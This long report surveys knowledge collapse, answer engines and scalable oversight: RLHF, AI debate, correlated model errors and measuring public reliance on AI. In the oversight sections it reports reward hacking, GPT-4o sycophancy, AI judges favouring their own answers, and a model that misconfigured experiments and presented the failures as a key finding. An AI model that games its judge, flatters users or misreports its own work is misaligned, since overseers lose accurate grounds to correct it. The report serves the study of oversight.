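Kallel and El Louadi's remaining doubt is about how people use the effort they save. Studies of customer-support workers and professional writers found that AI helped them finish tasks faster. If a gardener spends the saved hours testing something new and publishing the results, general knowledge could grow. AI can also make it easier to turn a private discovery into a clear public guide, which raises λ. If λ doubles, half the effort adds as much to general knowledge as before. But people can also spend the saved hours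 on things that add nothing to general knowledge, and the workplace studies didn't measure contributions to it.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model learns for private reasons. Real societies include people whose main work is passing on what they know, whom Robbins compares to the grandmothers who helped raise children in hunter-gatherer societies. These people keep passing on knowledge even when AI answers other people's questions. Their contribution, like one from AI, would prevent general knowledge from falling to zero.

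Many of the people who matter most for checking answers fit this description, including reporters, Wikipedia editors and university gardening advisers. Advice from a chatbot doesn't remove their reason to work. But reporters need an income and Wikipedia needs new recruits, and fewer visits to their sites could reduce both. So their contribution is less secure than Robbins's argument suggests.

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the model is too optimistic because markets pay well for private predictions about people and poorly for verification and public reasoning. This could explain why few businesses would replace the lost effort, though Fetzer doesn't measure it.

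Kallel and El Louadi suggest a test of the theory. If general knowledge is collapsing in a field, AI advice in that field should eventually get worse. Oumi's audit found that Google's Overviews became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence against a slow decline, because Google had changed the underlying model and the audit covered only four months.

### Why one fast aggregator can be worse than many local ones

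Even if people keep learning and sharing as much as before, AI can combine their knowledge poorly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person starts with one noisy hint, and the best estimate is the plain average of all the hints. People then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. The learning gap is the distance between their final shared estimate and the plain average.

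People listen mostly to their own group, so a large group hears its own views repeated and gains too much influence. In the model, if two-thirds of people belong to the majority, and two people in the same group are four times as likely to be connected as two people in different groups, the majority has three-quarters of the influence on the final belief.

An AI aggregator now joins in. It learns from everyone's current beliefs, giving some groups more weight than others, and reports a single estimate that people take into account. Then it learns from the beliefs it has just influenced. Its output follows this rule:

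a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

a(t) is the AI's estimate at time *t*, m(t) is the weighted average of people's beliefs at that time, and ρ is the weight on the AI's previous estimate. When ρ is low, the AI updates quickly.

A developer could choose the weights to cancel out the majority's extra influence, but it doesn't know exactly how divided the population is or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues therefore look for weights that help in a range of circumstances. Such weights exist if updating is slow enough, but there are essentially none if it is faster than a certain threshold. Fast updating can still help in particular cases.

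Training an AI too heavily on the majority does harm at any speed, at least when both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority is two-thirds of the population, the AI makes learning worse when more than 80% of its training weight falls on the majority. That could easily happen if the majority also writes most of what is online.

The paper's alternative is several local aggregators, such as local newspapers, each learning about one topic from people with first-hand information about it. In the model, local aggregators always improve learning compared with having no aggregator, and replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. This result follows partly from the assumptions that each local aggregator learns only from well-informed people and that those people rely on it more than others do. Real local newspapers can be wrong or biased. The model also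 can't show how much new reporting would help, because nobody in it receives new information after the start.

The worry about answer engines is that a single company's product replaces many separate local sources and updates quickly. Google's search index can pick up a new page within a day, as Germain's invented hot dog championship showed. Quick updates are useful when a voting deadline changes, but they leave little time to correct a page before an answer engine repeats it.

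### Does training on AI text ruin a model?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It is a separate problem from knowledge collapse and can happen even if people keep writing as much as ever. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) credit the best-known demonstration to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, in which language models trained on their own output became less varied and eventually produced text unlike the original.

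Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die produce no 2, a new die whose odds match those results can never land on 2, and neither can any die copied from it. Each number has about a 16% chance of not appearing in ten rolls, so on average about one of the six disappears in the first round. More disappear in later rounds, and none can return.

Rare facts are the most likely to disappear from text in this way. If one lawn guide in a hundred mentions that a herbicide harms a certain grass, a random sample of a hundred guides has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model that learns from such a sample might write fluent, mostly correct guides that all leave out the exception. Readers often need exceptions like this to spot a wrong answer.

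In the experiment, each new model learned mainly from the previous one's output, but developers can keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, found that models stopped getting steadily worse when AI-generated text was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. Suppose you keep 60 original rolls of the die, ten of each number, and add ten new rolls without a 2. The share of 2s falls only from 17% to 14%.

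Later work broadly supports this. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that models inevitably collapse when trained on AI-generated data alone, but stay stable if the share of real data is high enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified statistical model, in which even 1% real data makes an important difference.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, describes a less reassuring result, a 2024 proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit. A model whose errors stay limited can still gain little from more data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which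 a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Keeping human text in the training data stops errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't make AI text as good to learn from as human text.

Developers can also check synthetic data before they use it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on AI-written questions only after a stronger system has supplied verified answers. Each round adds to the earlier verified data and starts again from the same base model, so it doesn't build on the previous round's mistakes. The method needs a reliable way to verify answers, which is easier for arithmetic than for recent local events.

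An archive of human writing can keep a model's language varied but not its facts current. A complete copy of the web from 2022 doesn't contain the 2026 voting deadlines. An answer engine has to retrieve those from recent pages, which it can do only if it has access to the pages.

### When the better sites block AI

Many site owners tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages, to stay away. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that reputable news sites do this more often than sites that publish misinformation. A site that depends on advertising or subscriptions can lose income when an AI system repeats its articles, while a site that wants to spread a false story benefits from the repetition.

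The effect could be large even if most unreliable sites are small. In a hypothetical set of 100 reliable sites and 20 unreliable ones, 17% are unreliable. If 60 of the reliable sites and two of the unreliable ones block a crawler, the unreliable share of the sites it can still read rises to 31%, without anyone publishing anything new.

This doesn't show that answers have got worse by that much. Developers can filter out sites they know to be unreliable, give more weight to good ones, or pay for access. Other sites also repeat much of what a blocked newspaper reports. But a rewritten version may leave out the conditions attached to a claim and the original documents, which are most useful for checking it.

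### Do AI mistakes come back as sources?

An AI mistake can also end up in the material that later answers rely on. Suppose an Overview gives the wrong dose for a herbicide, and somebody repeats the dose in a gardening article. A later answer could retrieve that article and cite it for the same dose. A reader who opened the link would find that the article supported the answer.

Answer engines cite AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four of them 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classed about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

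The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the overall share would be about 23%.

Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing company Graphite, found much more AI writing in ChatGPT's citations, at 39% in January 2026 and 43% in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers publish many pages to influence those answers. That explains only part of the gap, since the January figure was still 21% for general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. The rise between January and June is more informative than either figure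 because the method stayed the same.

Google's Overviews may favour AI-generated pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Kakimov and colleagues of Overviews for questions about health, money and similar subjects. The Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for how highly each document ranked.

AI-written pages can be accurate. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with known answers. For each question, they collected ten web pages and gradually added 20 AI-written pages based on the originals. By the end, AI pages made up 67% of the collection and about 80% of the top ten results, but the accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 71%. The AI pages were more likely to be correct than the originals, at 67% against 52%.

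They then tried AI pages with deliberately altered names and numbers. These pages made up as much as 24% of the top ten results under a simple keyword-based ranking system, but a ranking system based on a language model filtered out nearly all of them. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them in either case, and accuracy fell by less than three percentage points with the simple system. So a good answer engine can resist some false pages, at least while accurate ones are still available for comparison.

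Independent evidence did disappear. Someone who checks an answer against three rewrites of the same page may become much more confident for no good reason.

Druck and Smith simulated what happens as this continues. They gave a model the pages an answer engine had cited and asked it the same question ten times. Then they had the model turn one of its answers into an article, added the article to the sources, and asked again. In 80% of 1,528 simulations, the answers ended up essentially identical. In one version, replacing just one of the original sources with the model's article raised the share of comparison questions with matching answers from 3% to 23%.

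The models cited their own articles disproportionately often, given how many there were. Chance partly determined which answers prevailed. Nine runs of a question about the best people to watch on the streaming site Twitch ended with different lists. In another simulation, about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at first but in none by the tenth round.

These simulations exaggerate how quickly this would happen, because no person published anything new while they ran. The questions also had no single correct answer, so the results show a loss of variety, not an increase in mistakes. If factual answers lost variety in the same way, the effect on error detection would be mixed. Everyone would see the same mistake, so more people would have a chance to report it, but fewer would notice it because the sources would agree.

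The closest documented case of a falsehood passing through AI and back into source material began with a deliberate hoax. Swedish scientists invented a disease and planted evidence of it online to see how AI would react, according to the Slovak broadcaster ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). Chatbots presented the disease as real, and it reached the scientific literature, as the American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) reports. The evidence included absurd clues, such as a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, the spaceship in *Star Trek*. The case shows that a false page can pass through AI systems and into publications that later readers would trust. Because people started this falsehood, it doesn't show how often AI mistakes return as sources, which is still unknown.

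A small drop in checking can do much more damage when mistakes get copied than when each answer disappears after one reader has seen it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each page containing a mistake leads, through AI answers, to an average of 0.8 new pages that repeat it. One original page then leads to five in total, counting itself. If people check less and the average rises to 0.9, the total doubles to ten. At an average of 1 or more, the total keeps growing until somebody intervenes.

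### What can developers buy or engineer?

Developers can prevent most of the damage from model collapse by keeping their archives of human writing, filtering new text, and verifying synthetic data where a reliable test exists. Filtering will remain imperfect as long as detectors miss a lot of AI text. In mathematics and programming, where computers can run the tests, new models may have better training material than the old ones had.

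AI developers can solve the problem of blocked sites by paying for access, because a newspaper that blocks their crawlers may still sell them a licence. They could also fund new work, such as herbicide trials or local reporting, although competitors could soon repeat the facts they paid for.

Chaimanowong (2026) warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that paying for human writing by volume can encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-generated work, unless the buyer can detect it. Chaimanowong models an alternative in which a platform shares some of its revenue with certain creators, so that more of them find it worthwhile to make valuable work by hand. In the model, this can work without a detector. But the model measures value by what an audience likes, and a popular article can still give wrong advice.

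Some losses affect the public more than the AI developer. When a programmer fixes a bug with a chatbot instead of on a public forum, the developer may still have the conversation and could train its next model on it, but no one else can read it or check the model's answers against it. Future AI systems could therefore have plenty to learn from while people outside the company have less to test them with.

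Developers can't buy information that nobody recorded. If no reporter attends a council meeting in 2027 and nobody films it, a company that needs to know in 2030 what the councillors said can only ask them what they remember.

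## What does this mean for human oversight of more capable AI?

Developers need people to judge a model's answers as well as to supply training material. A person who keeps a lawn can judge an answer about weeds, but judging a long analysis of a new herbicide takes a chemist. If a model knew more chemistry than any chemist, nobody could reliably spot its mistakes without help. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge unaided. These methods still depend on people checking things, so a public that checks less and a web with fewer sources might weaken them.

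### How people supervise a model

The usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is to train the model on human ratings. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. This rewards what raters prefer, which may not be what is true. If raters keep choosing confident wrong answers over hesitant right ones, the model learns to sound confident. Another AI can do the rating instead, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that AI ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

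An AI critic can help the rater by reading the answer first and pointing out possible faults. If the critic says that the cited page recommends a herbicide for only one type of grass, the rater can check this by reading a sentence, which is easier than finding the fault alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which people answered questions about a story with the help of a fallible AI assistant. The instructions suggested asking the assistant to criticise its own replies, but warned that it was very reluctant to contradict itself. They also suggested asking it for quotations and searching the story to check that they were real.

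*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate in short, alternating statements while a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If one debater says that a herbicide is safe for every lawn, the other can quote the line on the label that excludes some grasses. The judge then has to check only that line. The method relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

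Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only a few pixels of each picture. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. They also argued that, with perfect debaters, a judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems thought to be much larger than the class the same judge could settle directly. Neither result shows whether people judge debates well.

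### Does debate help people find the truth?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five versions of an experiment. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

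Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, which is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was true in some cases and false in others. Their accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The single adviser is closer to an answer engine, which also gives the reader one account. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident ones, worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

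AI judges benefited less from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a reason to be careful about replacing the human judge with a cheaper model.

Debate may be more useful during training than for settling single questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that adding a critic's turn to AI-rated training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. But oversight gets harder as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system got stronger.

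These methods also depend on people being able to judge each small part of a large problem, and they help only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts will still need judgements that experts disagree on, such as how much we can infer about a future AI system from a particular experiment.

### Why ordinary readers might matter

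Users' reactions may help train and test new models. The people paid to rate answers may use answer engines themselves, and judges may need independent sources to settle disputes between models. If all of this is true, oversight gets worse when the public stops checking and when sources disappear. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

User reactions reach developers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the flattery. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI also tested that model on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor. Little is known about how much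 weight companies give such reports. A test built from them also leaves out every mistake that users missed, so a model could improve on the test and still make those mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that people reward answers for looking well supported. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which AI search answers users prefer, found that users favoured answers with more citations and tended to mark down those that cited Wikipedia. Because people rarely open cited links, many users were probably rewarding the presence of citations rather than the content of the cited pages.

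A small drop in checking could change which answers training favours. Suppose users vote for either a plain right answer or a polished wrong one. Those who check always choose the right answer, while 60% of those who don't check choose the wrong one. The right answer gets 52% of the votes if 20% of users check, but only 46% if 10% do, and training on those votes would then favour the wrong answer. These numbers are invented, and developers would combine the votes with other signals, so the size of the effect is conjecture.

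Many paid raters and fact-checkers may copy their verdicts from answer engines, though this too is conjecture. If they do, their mistakes will tend to match the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain small enough to be due to chance. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more often than not. A system that sends its hardest questions to human raters would therefore gain little if the raters asked the same AI.

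Raters can use AI, though. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at fact-checking AI answers. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Irons and colleagues found similar results with retrieved passages.

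Those results also support the last step, that judges need sources. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could draw on a text hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from such a text to the judge. In experiments where debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering without help. Carro and colleagues' human judges improved even without a hidden text, so arguments alone can help. They can expose a contradiction or a bad inference, but they can't establish what a witness saw. The evidence that sources help judges is fairly good, but the claim that missing web pages have already weakened oversight of AI is still conjecture.

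### The case for leaving casual readers out

AI companies have other ways to find mistakes. They can pay doctors to rate medical answers, run benchmarks with known answers, and use software to compare every claim with its source. They can also combine AI and human ratings, which takes a group of raters rather than millions of readers. Jain and colleagues found that combining the two based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone.

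Human oversight may not lose much if casual readers stop checking AI answers. When the chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* was wrong, a typical participant did no better than chance. And if thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, giving users' reactions less weight could make models more truthful.

This is a strong case against relying on users' preferences, because a preference for a pleasant answer is weak evidence of its accuracy. The case against relying on users' reports is weaker, since a report that a herbicide killed somebody's lawn can reveal a mistake that the expert raters never thought to test for.

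Benchmarks also have faults. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models will keep guessing as long as the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost a point, a random guess would lose half a point on average, and a model would score higher by saying "I don't know." Developers can fix this by changing the scoring, but somebody still has to know the right answers. A benchmark about events in 2027 will need people who recorded what happened.

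### Do AI checkers share the authors' mistakes?

An AI checker is most useful when it fails on different questions from the AI that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Pairs from a set of 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, and pairs from a set of 71 did so 60% of the time. These rates are about double what chance would produce, or more. Someone who used one model to check another would see no disagreement in those cases. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder to catch by asking another model.

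The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had given the correct answer. Someone with the text of the law could have picked that answer out.

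Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option can be so plausible that nearly any model would choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to account for this. It has each model answer every question five times, counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, and compares this with how often the other models match on that question. The cause makes little difference to a user, though, because a second model that gives the same wrong answer can't correct the first.

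AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, where there are no multiple-choice options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together. People's errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters' errors are equally spread out and correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts cuts the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2.

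These tests don't measure how often two answer engines give the same false answer after searching the web. Searching could reduce shared errors if the engines find different good pages, or increase them if they find the same bad one. *The Decision to Verify* reports that people who consulted more AI systems were more accurate, but without that measurement, this result is weak support for using one answer engine to check another.

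AI judges can also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Models also favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names offers little protection.

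More capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's bias toward its own output and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

Some AI mistakes can be hard to catch even for an unbiased checker. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

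*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the tests. While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A checker that only compared the write-up with the data might miss the mistake, because the failures were in the data. To catch it, the checker would have to find out why the runs had failed.

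Using different models together can make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from several models. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on these single-model panels gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, while those on the mixed panels gave up wrong answers more often.

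### Proofs and records

In mathematics, a checker doesn't have to think like the author. Lean, a proof assistant, checks proofs by applying fixed logical rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's developers and users certified it as correct the next day.

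Nobody had to read all 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four requirements: the statement in the code had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code had to compile, it had to prove that exact statement, and the proof had to be valid. Software could test the last three, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Human experts had to check the first, and they had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

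*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records some of these checks. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, whose AI had also helped find the proof. Claude's preference for its own work couldn't affect the results, because the checkers apply rules of logic and don't rely on Claude's opinion. Dozens of other people also compiled the code themselves and got the same file.

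No program can check a claim about an event in this way, because the evidence is whatever people recorded. If all the records repeat the same mistaken account, two debating models could both quote it accurately, and a human judge who read it would have no reason to doubt either model.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, saw how much AI systems depend on such records when it tested chatbots on false claims. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models correctly rejected claims about the commentator Katie Hopkins and about images of a Jewish charity's ambulances. They did so by citing articles that people at Full Fact had published after investigating the claims.

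## How could a population's dependence on answer engines be measured?

Click-through rates are easy to collect, but on their own they are a poor measure of how much people depend on answer engines, because they don't show why someone didn't click. Suppose three people read an AI Overview about lawn weeds and none of them opens a link. One wrongly believes that Google never makes mistakes about gardening. Another has compared dozens of these answers with a good handbook and found them reliable. The third no longer needs the answer, having decided to pave over the lawn.

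People may also skip links to save time, whether or not they trust the answer. In a nine-country survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% cited information more reliable than what they got elsewhere.

Clicks are ambiguous too, because many people open a page to read more rather than to check anything. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) surveyed people in 27 countries and territories about why they click through to news stories. The most common reason was wanting more detail, given by 51% of those who click through from chatbots and 59% of those who click through from search engines. Chatbot users were more likely than search engine users to click to verify the news or find out about its source.

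Users can check an answer without clicking anything in the answer engine. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports that the web traffic company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. If they check ChatGPT's answers there, ChatGPT's logs won't show it.

### Which searches should count?

Even a simple figure, such as the share of searches that bring up an Overview, depends heavily on the choice of searches.

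| Study | Searches | Period | Share with an Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everything 900 US adults searched for on Google | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | A fixed set from nine existing collections, run as if from the US | 2025 | 67% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Everything their US participants searched for on desktop computers | January to February 2026 | About 42% |
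| Xu and colleagues | Searches trending in the US | March to April 2026 | 13.7% |

The highest figure is older than the two from 2026, so the increase in Google's Overviews over time can't explain why it is higher. The kind of search matters more. According to *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 89% of the 11,372 searches in the 2024 version of the fixed set came from three collections of questions. Trending searches, by contrast, are mostly about sport and other news, and Google often withholds Overviews on fast-changing topics.

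Aral and colleagues also found that, in the seven countries that already had Overviews in 2024, Google answered 74% of questions with an Overview in 2025, but only 45% of statements and 15% of searches for a particular website. At these rates, a set of searches with 90% questions and the rest split evenly between the other two kinds would bring up an Overview about 70% of the time. If only 20% were questions and the rest were again split evenly, the figure would be 39%, even though Google treated each kind of search the same way in both sets.

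A fixed set of searches is still useful for tracking what Google does. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in both years, and the share showing Overviews in the US rose from 42% to 67%, so the change must have come from Google rather than from users. The 2024 figure matches Agarwal and Sen's by coincidence. To estimate how often people see Overviews, researchers need a record of what they search for.

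The choice affects any estimate of lost visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews removed about 230 clicks per thousand searches that had one. If that effect were the same everywhere, a thousand searches of all kinds would lose 32 clicks with Overviews on 13.7% of them, 97 with Overviews on 42% and 154 with Overviews on 67%.

### What to measure instead of clicks

Five other measures would come closer to what matters for catching mistakes. Each has gaps, so a useful study would combine several.

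| Measure | Where the data could come from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that people check | Browser logs combined with short surveys | How carefully people read, and checks on other devices or in books |
| Share of known errors that users notice | Tests using answers that auditors have found to be wrong | Errors that the auditors missed too |
| Time from error to public correction | Daily copies of answers, and records of complaints | Errors nobody has found, and people misled before the correction |
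| Number of independent sources behind a belief | Interviews about how people know something, followed by tracing the pages they name | Sources people have forgotten, and pages that copy without credit |
| Performance when the answer engine is removed | Experiments that hide answers, or unplanned outages | Slow loss of skill, if the removal comes too early |

The share of answers checked is close to *a* in the earlier model, but it should include checks made anywhere, not only on cited pages. The share of known errors noticed combines *a* and *d*, and also includes people who recognise a mistake from prior knowledge. Auditors can measure this share only for errors they have found, so if users and auditors tend to miss the same errors, the measured share will be too high.

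Average correction times can be misleading because they leave out mistakes that are never corrected. Suppose a company corrects four of ten mistakes after nine days each and never corrects the other six. The average correction time is nine days, yet 60% of the mistakes are still there a month later. The share still uncorrected after a fixed time is a better measure. Answers also vary between searches, so researchers would have to repeat each search many times before deciding that a mistake was gone.

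Counting independent sources takes more work than counting links, because several pages may have copied the same source. Researchers would have to find out where each page got its information, which is practical for a few dozen beliefs but not for thousands.

Removing the answer engine shows how well people manage without it. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who had written essays with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. They consider this weak evidence because the study was small and short. A temporary drop may also mean only that people need time to adjust to a different tool, as they would to an unfamiliar keyboard.

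### What people say about checking

Surveys can ask about checks that leave no trace in a browser. In November 2026, the Samuel Neaman Institute at the Technion, an Israeli university, published such a survey with Shenkar College, Wikimedia Israel and the Israel Internet Association. It covered a representative sample of 1,226 Jewish and Arab adults in Israel (Trabelsi Hadad, 2026, *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד*). About 38% said they check AI answers against other sources, and 53% knew that AI can give wrong information.

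Another result from the same survey seems more reassuring. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check* reports that 55% regularly read AI summaries and then consult other sources, while 28% rely on the summaries alone. Some of that 55% may consult other sources out of interest rather than to check the summary, which would explain why fewer people say they check.

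Wording could also change the result. The Jerusalem Post describes the 38% as people who "verify" answers, while The Yeshiva World's *AI RELIANCE* describes them as comparing answers with other sources. Someone who glances at a second page might say they compared sources but not that they verified the answer.

The meaning of the 38% also depends on who it covers. The Yeshiva World notes that the survey's figures on what people ask AI about, such as the 78% who had asked about health, cover only people who had used AI in the past month. If the 38% instead covers all respondents and, say, 80% of them use AI, then nearly half of users check.

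Groups that used AI less were also less aware of its limits, so heavy use didn't simply go with carelessness. Among people aged 18 to 34, who used chatbots most, 61% knew that AI can be wrong, compared with 41% of those aged 55 and over.

American surveys have asked more about reading and trust. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, from February 2026, found that 60% of US adults said they read the summaries at the top of search results, and 10% weren't sure. Pew's earlier *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* surveyed 5,153 adults and found that 53% of those who had seen summaries had at least some trust in them, though only 6% trusted them a lot. Trust doesn't reliably show whether people check the summaries, because people with little trust may still not check, and people with high trust may have it because their earlier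 checks went well.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries who had seen an AI search answer in the past week how often they click through to the sources. Their answers were "always" (8%), "often" (25%), "sometimes" (37%), "rarely" (18%) and "never" (10%).

This result and Pew's browsing data both suggest that most people don't usually click, and the institute considers the two broadly consistent, but the rates are far apart. If the 8% who say "always" saw an average number of AI answers and clicked every time, they alone would produce clicks on 8% of answers. In the Pew data, Chapekis and colleagues logged clicks on cited links in about 1% of visits. Adding clicks on ordinary results brings that figure to 9%, which would leave only about one percentage point for everyone who said "often" or "sometimes".

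The comparison isn't exact, since the survey covered six countries and the logs covered only Americans. The logs also included a click only if it was on one of the first three cited links and that link was the next thing the person opened. But these differences seem too small to explain the gap. People probably overestimate how often they click, or remember the few times they did. Researchers could measure the exaggeration directly by asking a panel the survey question and recording the panel's clicks with a browser extension.

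A figure can also be low because it includes people who never use the product. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so over 40% of the people who did said they always or often click through. The summary at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% beside a figure for active users, which makes it easy to misread as a share of users. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that about one in four ChatGPT users in the UK say they click its links. That figure comes from an Ipsos survey for a publishers' association, which has an interest in showing that few people click.

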